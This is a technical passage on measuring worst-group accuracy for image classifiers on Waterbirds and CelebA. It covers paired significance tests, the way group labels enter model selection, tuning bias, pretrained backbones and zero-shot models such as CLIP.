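### Comparing two methods on the same pictures

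When two networks classify the same images, treating their scores as independent wastes information. Most images are easy for both networks or hard for both, and only the images on which the networks disagree show which is better.

Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA make a good test case. Group DRO scored 88.9% on the worst group and equal sampling 83.3%, or 160 and 150 of the 180 blond men. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference is 5.6 points with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 12.7, so equal sampling might really be as good. The published scores don't show how far the two networks failed on the same pictures. Here are two invented possibilities, both consistent with the scores:

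| | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 147 | 135 |
| Only group DRO right | 13 | 25 |
| Only equal sampling right | 3 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 17 | 5 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 1.3 to 9.8 points | −1.3 to 12.4 points |
| *p*-value, McNemar's test | 0.02 | 0.15 |

McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If the two networks were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other. With a large overlap there are 16 disagreements, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 is about 2%. With a small overlap there are 40, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 is 15%. Only the first result would be fair evidence for group DRO, although the scores are the same in both cases.

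Under this test, one network must classify at least six more pictures correctly than the other before the difference can pass the usual 5% threshold. Five disagreements that all favour one network give a *p*-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. Six pictures are 3.3 points for blond men and 0.9 points for waterbirds on land.

A paired bootstrap does the same job and is easier to extend. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the usual recipe for a single score: draw 2,000 new samples of the test items with replacement, calculate the accuracy on each, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval. To compare two networks on blond men, a tester would:

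1. Draw 180 of the pictures at random, allowing repeats.
2. Score both networks on that same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the same two percentiles of the differences.

Sampling men instead of pictures, and including all of a man's pictures each time he is drawn, would also account for the repeated faces. The tester should still compare accuracy on one named group, because taking each network's lowest group score in every sample would bring back the bias of the minimum that Lum and colleagues warn about.

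As described, both procedures compare two trained networks rather than two *training methods*, and another seed might reverse the result. To account for error from both the choice of seed and the choice of test images, a researcher can train several networks with each method and resample both the networks and the images in every round of the bootstrap. All these calculations need a record of which images each network got right, which is a file of a few thousand zeros and ones. If papers released this file, others could make the paired comparison without training anything.

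### What the balanced average and the gap add

The balanced average is less noisy than the worst-group score because it doesn't depend on a single group. In the CelebA results above, its spread for ERM was 1.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the worst group. It also avoids the bias that comes from taking a minimum. Its weakness is that high accuracy on some groups can offset low accuracy on another. A network with accuracies of 100%, 100%, 100% and 70% has a balanced average of 92.5%, and so does one with 95%, 93%, 92% and 90%.

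*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* also reports scores between the balanced average and the worst-group score. Each is the lowest average the network could have if the mix of groups moved a limited distance away from equal shares. For ERM on CelebA, the balanced average is 81.2% and the worst-group score is 44.9%, while the scores in between fall from 73.8% for the smallest distance in the paper to 57.8% for the largest. Someone who expects the mix of groups to change, but not to consist entirely of blond men, may find such a score more realistic. *Stylized Meta-Album* tries a simpler compromise for choosing between models, a score based on the three worst groups.

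Several papers also report a gap. *SegDebias* defines it as average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, whereas *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) subtracts the worst group's accuracy from the best group's. For the imagined Waterbirds network, the gap is 25.1 points when measured from the adjusted average, 15.9 from the raw average, 14.4 from the balanced average and 26.9 from the best group. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it was calculated.

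A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy is also a poor goal in itself, because a network can reach it by getting worse on the large groups. A network that is 70% accurate in every group has no gap. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) nevertheless states that its objective is to minimize this gap. In the CelebA results above, Just Train Twice cut the gap from 50.4 points to 8.1. Higher worst-group accuracy accounted for 34.8 points of that reduction, and lower average accuracy accounted for the other 7.6.

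## Tuning a method and accounting for the group labels it uses

Before testing a model, researchers choose a learning rate, a penalty on large weights and a stopping point for training. They usually make these choices, known as *model selection*, by comparing scores on validation images. The choices greatly affect scores on both benchmarks. With different penalties and stopping points, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network scored from 6.7% to 60.0% on its worst Waterbirds group.

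A researcher who tunes a method by worst-group accuracy must know the group of every validation image, so a method can depend on group labels even if it never trains on them.

### Where methods use group labels

The table sorts methods by their use of group labels and gives the number of images that would need these labels, assuming the standard training and validation sets. It leaves out the test images, which always need group labels for a worst-group score.

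| Use of group labels | Examples | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and model selection | Group DRO, balancing by group | 5,994 | 182,637 |
| Retraining on held-out images and model selection | Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| Model selection only | Just Train Twice (JTT) | 1,199 | 19,867 |
| None | Any method that ignores groups in training and is tuned without them | 0 | 0 |

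**Subsampling by group** is the simplest way to use group labels in training. The researcher discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, then trains as usual. In Waterbirds the smallest group has 56 images, so 224 of the 4,795 training images remain. In CelebA, 5,548 of 162,770 remain. Drawing a new sample for each pass lets the network train on more of the data. Subsampling by *class* needs no group labels and keeps far more images, but it leaves the link between birds and backgrounds as strong as before.

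**JTT** tries to find the rare images without labels:

1. Train a network by ERM for *T* passes, stopping while it still gets many of the rare images wrong.
2. Collect the training images it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with *λ* copies of each image in the error set and one copy of every other image.
4. Train a new network on this set by ERM.
5. Repeat with other settings and keep the network with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

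Only the last step uses group labels. Liu and colleagues chose *T* = 60 and *λ* = 100 for Waterbirds, and *T* = 1 and *λ* = 50 for CelebA.

Their analysis of the error set helps explain why the method works. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, so it had about 257 images. Working back from the published shares, about 136 were waterbirds on water, 69 were landbirds on water and only about four were landbirds on land. With 100 copies of each image in the error set, the background becomes a much weaker predictor of the class, because waterbirds rise from 1.6% to about 56% of the images with a land background and fall from 85% to about 67% of those with a water background.

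JTT comes close to balancing the groups without using group labels in training. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. It fell to 80.7% when they removed the waterbirds on water from the set, even though those birds fit the misleading correlation. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so copying them also corrects the imbalance between classes. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set were blond women.

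**DFR** comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It trains only a small part of the network on images with group labels:

1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's features into a score for each class.
3. Draw equally many images from every group in a held-out set.
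4. Train a new last layer on these images, choosing the strength of its penalty on other held-out images.

If half of the Waterbirds validation set is used for retraining, the balanced sample has only about 266 images. That can be enough only if the frozen network's features already encode both the bird and the background, and the only fault was that the old last layer gave the background too much weight.

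DFR appears to make better use of the validation labels than JTT. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, list worst-group accuracies of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for DFR, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. DFR also takes far less computation, since it retrains one layer instead of training a second network.

### What JTT loses without group labels

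Liu and colleagues tuned JTT and two other methods twice, once for worst-group validation accuracy and once for average validation accuracy. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one, which gives more weight to the images that the first finds hard. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss on the fraction of images with the highest losses. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

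| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without group labels in the validation set, JTT lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. It then did worse than ERM tuned with those labels, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. Tuning with group labels therefore mattered more than using JTT instead of ERM, at least for these networks from 2021.

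Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty and longer training. That makes sense for CelebA, where blond men hardly affect the average. It is more surprising for Waterbirds, whose validation set has balanced backgrounds. Liu and colleagues probably tuned on the adjusted average, as they did in their results, which weights each group by its share of the training set, so the rare groups still counted for little.

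JTT may not need many labels, however. Liu and colleagues also tuned it on random parts of the validation sets:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

(The drop at one twentieth occurs on Waterbirds, although the paper's caption places it on CelebA.) A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set has about 13 waterbirds on land, and a twentieth of the CelebA set has about nine blond men. Such small samples can still rule out settings that are far worse than the rest. The identical CelebA scores suggest that the same network was selected at three of the four sizes. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one method with few candidate settings, and 13 birds would not be enough to distinguish between two good settings.

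### Simple balancing and well-tuned ERM as rivals

If JTT works mainly by rebalancing the groups, a researcher who has group labels could balance the groups directly. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) state their finding in their title, *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*. Sagawa and colleagues' results had already suggested this, since equal sampling gave most of group DRO's gain.

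A later comparison by Yang and colleagues (2023) supports the same conclusion. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reprints these worst-group accuracies from it, in percent. The last two columns show the figures in the JTT paper, which copied those for group DRO from Sagawa and colleagues:

| Method | Waterbirds, Yang | CelebA, Yang | Waterbirds, JTT paper | CelebA, JTT paper |
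|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| JTT | 72.0 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 87.4 | – | – |
| Reweighting | 86.9 | 89.7 | – | – |
| DFR | 91.0 | 90.4 | – | – |

Resampling draws images from small categories more often, and reweighting gives their losses more weight. In Yang and colleagues' results, reweighting beat group DRO by 8.3 points on Waterbirds and roughly matched it on CelebA. JTT did far worse than its own paper reported, and its CelebA score had a standard deviation of 10.2 points. These results are dated, but they are a good reason to include balancing methods such as resampling and reweighting in any new comparison.

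It is hard to tell whether the balancing methods used group labels. The paper that reprints the scores describes resampling and reweighting as corrections for class size, which would need no group labels. But its summary of label use lists resampling among the methods that use group labels in training, and reweighting among those that use them at no stage. Readers should check the code before treating reweighting's 89.7% on CelebA as a result obtained without group labels.

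Ye and colleagues cite LaBonte and colleagues (2024), who found that the usual ways of balancing classes give inconsistent results across datasets.

ERM deserves as much tuning as the methods meant to beat it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) studied a related problem, in which a model is trained on several kinds of data and then tested on a new kind. According to Delzer and Bender's summary of this and later comparisons, standard ERM sometimes matched or exceeded the specialized methods when all were tested the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

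Unequal tuning is easy to find in the older results. In the JTT paper, ERM was tuned over three combinations of learning rate and penalty. On Waterbirds, JTT was tuned over the same three combined with three values of *T*, and then over several values of *λ* for each of those nine combinations. Part of this difference is unavoidable because JTT has more settings. It is fairer to give every method the same number of random tries over its own settings, with ranges wide enough to include strong penalties and early stopping for ERM.

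### How luck affects the choice of settings

Trying more settings also gives chance more opportunities. Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings on Waterbirds, and all of them have a true accuracy of 85% on waterbirds on land. The validation set has 133 such birds, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 133) = 3.1 points

The highest of 20 independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The best setting would therefore appear to score about 90.8%, or 5.8 points too much. The same calculation for other cases gives:

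| Validation images in the rare group | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 (half of the Waterbirds set) | +5.1 points | +8.2 points | +11.0 points |
| 133 (Waterbirds, waterbirds on land) | +3.6 points | +5.8 points | +7.8 points |
| 182 (CelebA, blond men) | +3.1 points | +4.9 points | +6.6 points |

The excess is smaller in practice because real settings are not independent. All the networks classify the same 133 birds, and a bird half hidden by leaves is hard for most of them. Stopping a training run one pass later gives nearly the same network. An easy set of birds raises every setting's score, so it can't make one setting look better than another. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). For the best of 20 settings, it falls from 5.8 points to 4.1 at *ρ* = 0.5 and to 1.8 at *ρ* = 0.9.

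The excess is in the validation score. The selected network would still average 85% on test images that played no part in the choice, so a drop of a few points from validation to test is normal. But if the researcher selects the network by its *test* score, the published result includes the excess. With 642 test birds and 20 independent settings, the excess would be about 2.6 points, which is larger than the improvement claimed in many papers.

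Noise can also lead a researcher to choose a worse setting, which lowers the test score. Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 88% and another 85%. If their errors are independent, the worse setting scores higher on 133 birds about a quarter of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, this happens about 1% of the time. Small differences between similar networks are therefore easier to detect than the standard error of a single score suggests.

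### Tuning when minority images are scarce

Many real projects lack validation sets as good as those of Waterbirds and CelebA. Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study covers a harder case, in which data is scarce and a very strong misleading correlation also holds in the validation set. They made two versions of each dataset, one with the misleading cue spread symmetrically over the classes and one with it spread asymmetrically.

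They compared five ways of correcting a network that had already learned the wrong cue:

- Group DRO and DFR, which rely on group labels.
- P-ClArC, which finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- RR-ClArC, which finds the same direction and penalizes the network for being sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which makes small changes to pictures that would change the network's answer, and adds the changed pictures to the training data.

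All of these except CFKD need group labels. Delzer and Bender ran each of the four once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. The second run shows the results a user could expect without labelling images by hand.

The three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved results most consistently. SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very small groups, so it could not reliably replace human labels. Delzer and Bender also found that model selection and tuning were unreliable because the validation data had too few minority images.

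The ranking warrants caution for two reasons. Bender was also the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD. The study also applied group DRO to an already biased network to keep the comparison uniform, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training. The ranking therefore provides little evidence about how group DRO performs when used in the usual way.

The finding about model selection holds whichever method is best, and simple arithmetic supports it. If only 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set were pictured on land, as in the training set, it would contain about 13 waterbirds on land. A setting with a true accuracy of 85% on this group would classify all 13 correctly 12% of the time. Among 20 independent settings of that quality, at least one would have a perfect score 92% of the time, and often several would tie, so a researcher would be choosing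 almost at random.

JTT still achieved good results with 13 birds, probably because the candidates in that experiment differed by tens of points. Its score fell by more than ten points when only about seven birds remained. A few minority images can show that a network has failed completely, but they are no use for fine adjustments.

### How recent papers choose their networks

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, whose method trains with group labels, tunes every method by random search. It selects the settings with the best worst-group accuracy and then trains with three seeds. The paper acknowledges that even methods designed to work without group labels depend on them for this selection. Its scores for "label-free" methods therefore show how well they perform when group labels are available for tuning. Using the same tuning procedure for every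 method makes the paper's own experiments comparable, but it also copied many of the competing methods' scores from earlier papers.

Ye and colleagues tried to avoid group labels altogether. Their method trains a network by ERM, estimates its uncertainty on each held-out image, and retrains the last layer with the images weighted according to this uncertainty. They used half the validation set for retraining and the other half to select models. When group labels were unavailable, they selected by *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on the class where the network does worst. They report worst-group accuracies of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

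The Waterbirds score is partly due to the balanced backgrounds of the validation set. Ye and colleagues sampled the two classes equally often in retraining, so their network trained on nearly equal numbers of images from all four groups without using group labels. When they retrained on only a tenth of the validation set, the score fell to 83.0%.

CelebA is a stricter test of the approach because only 6% of its blond validation images show men, which makes worst-class accuracy a weak guide to accuracy on that group. If a network gets 90% of blond women right, raising its accuracy on blond men from 40% to 85% would raise its accuracy on the blond class only from 87.0% to 89.7%. The 84.4% on CelebA is therefore better evidence for the method than the higher score on Waterbirds.

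The same paper also lists LfF among the methods that use no group labels in training or validation, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues obtained exactly these scores by tuning LfF with validation group labels. Without such tuning, LfF scored 44.1% and 24.4% in their experiments. A reader of the newer table would overestimate LfF's accuracy without group labels by 34 points on Waterbirds and 53 on CelebA, and underestimate the new method's lead over it.

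*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the missing group labels with groups that the network finds itself. The method builds a tree by repeatedly dividing the training images of each class into those it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. To choose the tree's depth, it sorts the validation images into the easy and hard branches of each predicted class and uses the lowest accuracy among these branches as the score. It keeps a deeper tree only if this score stays within 1.96 standard errors of the best so far. For example, with 133 images and a best score of 85%, the tolerance would be 6.1 percentage points.

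Garg and colleagues report that this substitute closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their five benchmarks. It makes sense when the hard branches collect the rare groups, and theirs contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. On a new dataset, a user would need some group labels to check whether they do. The tolerance is a good idea for any selection rule, because it stops a researcher from treating every small difference as an improvement.

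### Whether group labels in validation are a fair assumption

The main argument for tuning with group labels on the validation set is that it requires less labelling than the training set would. The validation set is about a quarter of the size of the training set in Waterbirds and an eighth in CelebA, and JTT needed only a fraction of it. Anyone who reports a worst-group score must label the test images anyway, so labelling a few hundred more for tuning adds little work. Someone worried about a particular shortcut would also be foolish to choose a network without checking for it.

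The argument against tuning with group labels is that someone must know the shortcut in advance to label it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of JTT and many similar methods. In a collection of medical scans, the misleading cue might be a hospital's marker that nobody has noticed. Delzer and Bender point out that even when people know the cue, labelling it by hand is often infeasible, and that a small dataset may contain too few minority images to tune on. In such cases, good results on Waterbirds overstate what the method would achieve.

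Each argument is right for a different use. When the shortcut is known, it is fair to assume that validation group labels are available, but JTT should then be compared with DFR, which trains on the same labels. If training on some of them works better, there is little reason to use them only for tuning. When the shortcut is unknown, even a single choice based on group labels gives the method information that its users wouldn't have.

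Researchers can serve both kinds of reader by tuning their method twice, as Liu and colleagues did, and reporting both scores. They should also state how many settings they tried for each method, including ERM, and how many images from the rarest group they used to choose among those settings.

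## Choosing the pretrained network

Most of the scores so far come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A different backbone can change a score as much as a different training method. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 scored 68.8% on its worst Waterbirds group when trained with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. ConvNeXt Large, a larger and newer network with more pretraining, reached 88.9% with ERM.

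### Better features or a better last layer

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether robustness methods improve a network's features or only how its last layer uses them. They trained each network, then retrained its last layer with DFR. A jump in the score would mean that the features were already good and the old last layer was using them badly.

For the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across all the datasets tested, no robustness method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. Group DRO's advantage thus came mostly from the last layer. The ERM features still contained information about the background, since a new last layer trained on them to predict land or water was about 91% accurate in its worst group.

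The researchers then trained 78 networks on each of the two benchmarks, with different designs and kinds of pretraining. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose roughly linearly with average accuracy across networks. Before retraining, the relationship was much weaker. Many Waterbirds networks scored around 20% on the worst group regardless of their average accuracy, and no CelebA network exceeded 51%. A stronger backbone can therefore greatly improve ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while ERM on CelebA still misclassifies about half of the blond men.

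Some of the networks did well without any training on the target images except in the last layer. These are worst-group accuracies after retraining, in percent:

| Backbone and pretraining | Test | Only the last layer trained | Whole network trained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | Waterbirds | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| ConvNeXt Large, ImageNet-22k | Waterbirds | 94.0 | 94.3 |
| ConvNeXt XLarge, ImageNet-22k | CelebA | 88.3 | 92.2 (best of all backbones) |

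The 92.9% for ResNet-50 differs from the 91.1% above, presumably because the training settings differed. ImageNet-1k, the usual version, has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-22k, also called ImageNet-21k, is about ten times as large.

The ConvNeXt features were almost as good for Waterbirds before the network was trained on that dataset as after. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining. Training improved the features more on CelebA, but the pretrained features already gave most of the accuracy.

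Their best results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, came from a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then trained further on ImageNet-1k. That extra stage of pretraining added 2.9 points on Waterbirds, about as much as group DRO's lead over equal sampling in the original experiments. These results are from 2022 and came from training the last layer on validation images, which most of the competing methods did not do.

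The 97.2% is also suspiciously high, because the misfiled landbirds should limit a network that recognized every bird correctly to about 93%. The network made at most 18 mistakes among the waterbirds on land, so it must have given at least 25 of the roughly 43 misfiled birds the faulty label "waterbird". A backbone that can tell a towhee from a sparrow can more easily learn that towhees are labelled as waterbirds, so part of the improvement may come from learning the dataset's labelling errors.

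Pretraining mattered more on Waterbirds than on CelebA. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds, but came much closer to the pretrained networks on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. Among the pretrained versions, the one trained with ImageNet's labels did best, and those pretrained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, were close behind.

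The effect of regularization also depended on whether the last layer was retrained. On CelebA, training without a penalty on large weights gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best penalty, and the highest afterwards. One kind of image alteration, random erasing, did hurt the features for Waterbirds. It blanks out a block of each training image, and the block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

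### Vision transformers against convolutional networks

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which build up a representation of an image from small neighbouring areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, concluded that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, provided the pretraining dataset is large enough.

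Here are their main ERM results on Waterbirds beside those from three other papers, in percent:

| Source | Backbone | Pretraining | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 89.3 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | DeiT-B/16 (same design) | ImageNet-1k | 44.6 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 75.1 |
| Ghosal and colleagues | BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 63.5 |
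| Izmailov and colleagues | ConvNeXt Large | ImageNet-22k, then 1k | 88.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-base | ImageNet-21k | 69.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | ViT-base | ImageNet-1k | 49.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 72.6 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | ViT | not compared | 63.1 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 | not compared | 74.9 |

More pretraining data helped in every matched pair. The transformer's advantage is less certain, because ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, came within half a point of the best ViT. Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks across their 78 networks. The transformers pretrained only on ImageNet-1k did clearly worse than the ResNets.

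The same design and pretraining dataset gave 89.3% in one paper and 69.9% in another. The fine-tuning settings are a likely reason. Ghosal and colleagues enlarged the transformers' input to 384 by 384 pixels and trained the base version for 2,000 steps, compared with 500 for the convolutional networks. For a smaller transformer, they found that average accuracy stopped improving after about 30 passes through the data, while accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about 50. Stopping at the best average accuracy could therefore produce a network that is much less accurate on the rare groups.

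Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both land and water, the test that best isolates the effect of the background. When ViT-B/16 classified a bird correctly on one background, its prediction stayed the same on the other 93.9% of the time, compared with 71.9% for DeiT-B/16. The pairs were made from all 11,788 CUB photographs, and about 41% of the birds had appeared in the networks' training data, so the figures for new birds could be lower.

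Models pretrained on more data still needed examples that break the correlation. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from training, leaving about six, the ResNet's accuracy on this group fell to roughly chance. The transformer's accuracy also fell, but more slowly.

Their CelebA scores, which reach 94.1%, are for recognizing *grey* hair, so they are not comparable with scores for blond hair. Men made up 80% of the grey-haired people. The benefit of more pretraining was also less consistent on this task, since the smallest ResNet scored 87.7% with ImageNet-21k and 90.9% with ImageNet-1k.

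More recent work gives transformers no clear lead. In 2025, Ye and colleagues' retraining method raised the two ViTs in the table to 86.8% and 86.4%, so a 20-point difference from pretraining shrank to 0.4 points once the last layer had been corrected. Their ResNet-50 still did best, at 92.2%. In 2026, Roder and Schweighofer moved all their methods from ResNet-50 to a ViT:

| Method | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT, worst group |
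|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 63.1 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 87.7 |
| Background swapping | 93.0 | 90.8 |

These four methods stayed in the same order, which gives some support for comparing methods on an old backbone. The drop from one column to the next is weaker evidence against transformers, because Roder and Schweighofer converted the settings with a general recipe and did not retune them. ERM's score on the ViT also had a standard deviation of 10.4 points over five runs.

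### Test birds in the pretraining data

CUB's maintainers warn that its photographs overlap with ImageNet's. Both collections drew on Flickr, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on pictures in the CUB test set. Pasting a bird from one of these pictures onto a new background barely changes the bird's own pixels.

Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-22k also has classes for many of the bird types in Waterbirds, and they think this explains why the ConvNeXt did so well without training on Waterbirds. A network pretrained on ImageNet-22k has already learned to name these birds from other photographs. That is a legitimate skill, but it means that the Waterbirds score depends partly on whether the pretraining labels included the right species.

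Shared *photographs* probably matter less than shared species. Suppose that 5% of the test birds in a group were in the pretraining data (an invented figure), and that the network would otherwise classify 85% of them correctly. If it got all of them right because it had seen them before, the group's score would rise by 5% of 15 points, or 0.75 points. In general, the gain can't exceed the overlapping share multiplied by the error rate, so only a large overlap could account for a gain like the 20 points between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt.

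The last-layer experiments measure the whole benefit of pretraining, so they can't separate the effects of repeated photographs, familiar species and generally better features. The networks pretrained without labels on the same ImageNet pictures did nearly as well as the one pretrained with labels, so the species labels can't be the only source of the benefit.

To measure the effect of duplicates, a tester can use software that finds near-identical images to match the original CUB test photographs against the pretraining set, then score the network with and without the matches. The search should use the original photographs because the new Waterbirds backgrounds would hide many matches. The search is much harder for CLIP and other models trained on billions of web images, and for these models it should also cover CelebA, since its pictures come from the web too.

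The overlap would also narrow the gap between groups. The Waterbirds backgrounds are random with respect to the photograph, so familiar birds should be about equally common on land and on water in the test set. Familiarity would raise accuracy in both groups, but more in the group with more errors, which would make the network look less dependent on the background.

### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

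CLIP, first published in 2021, needs no training on a benchmark's labels. It consists of one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*). CLIP was trained on millions of images with captions. Training moved each image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions in the same batch.

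To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a landbird", and the model picks the closest one:

predicted class = the class *c* with the highest similarity(image, description of *c*)

In *zero-shot* classification, the model receives no labelled examples of the task. It never trains on the skewed Waterbirds images, so any reliance on the background that Waterbirds measures must come from pretraining.

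Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models in 2026, including a large open version of CLIP. SAM 3 is a model that outlines whatever object a user names, and they took its answer to be the class with the larger outlined area. Their overall accuracy is the raw average:

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-bigG-14) | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% |
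| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 86.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained by ERM | 74.9% | 93.6% |

CLIP's worst-group accuracy of 31.5% may not be due only to reliance on the background, because its overall accuracy of 60.0% suggests another problem. Landbirds make up 78% of the test set, so a program that always answered "landbird" would score higher overall. Since CLIP classified at least 31.5% of every group correctly, its overall accuracy means that it classified at most 68% of landbirds correctly and called at least 32% of them waterbirds.

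The word "landbird" may be part of the problem. People rarely caption a photograph of a warbler "landbird", so CLIP may not have learned the word well. CLIP chooses whichever of the two labels is more similar to the picture, and a poorly chosen word can lower one label's similarity to every picture, whatever the background.

The same paper has evidence that CLIP can stay accurate when backgrounds change, if the class names are familiar. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, CLIP's worst-group accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 92.4% across six versions of the test. In one version it scored 90.3%, compared with 34.5% for a ResNet-50 trained by ERM. Roder and Schweighofer attribute this to the many dog pictures in CLIP's training data and to a weaker natural link between breed and setting. The pictures may also suit CLIP because an image generator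 made them from written descriptions, and CLIP matches pictures to text.

A more careful Waterbirds test would try several wordings. Yang and colleagues used 80 templates when they trained CLIP further, including one that adds "a type of bird" after the label. A tester could also give CLIP all 200 species names, then convert its answer to landbird or waterbird. If the worst-group score rose sharply, the two class names would have caused much of the failure. The tester should choose the wording on validation images, like any other setting.

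On CelebA, Yang and colleagues found that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour that ordinary networks learn. This is plausible, because web captions describe many kinds of people and CLIP did not train on CelebA's mix of groups. CLIP could still have a low worst-group score, because it might classify hair as blond or brown differently from CelebA's labellers, and each difference would count as an error.

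Prompts are also hard to word for this test. "Blond" is easy to describe, but "not blond" includes people with black or grey hair, bald people and people wearing hats, and a prompt about dark hair would leave some of them out. English writers often use "blonde" for women and "blond" for men, so the choice of spelling might bring gender back into the test.

Further training can add a new shortcut or remove an old one. Yang and colleagues adjusted only the layers that connect CLIP's image and text networks, using a penalty that separates the bird from the background. On Waterbirds, they report worst-group accuracy higher than ERM's by 23% with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and by 32% with a ViT version, at the same average accuracy. The method doesn't need a background label for every image because the background can be described in words, but someone still has to decide that the background is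 misleading.

### Asking a model to ignore the background

Qwen3-VL's much better score depended on its prompt. Roder and Schweighofer asked it whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species and added, "Ignore the background for your answer."

A user could reasonably include the instruction, but doing so reveals to the model which cue is misleading. Like the score of a method that uses group labels, the 70.6% therefore shows what the model can do when a person already knows the problem. The score without the instruction better indicates how the model would handle a shortcut that nobody has noticed. A tester should report both scores, ideally with a third from a prompt that asks only for the species, to check whether the model recognizes the bird.

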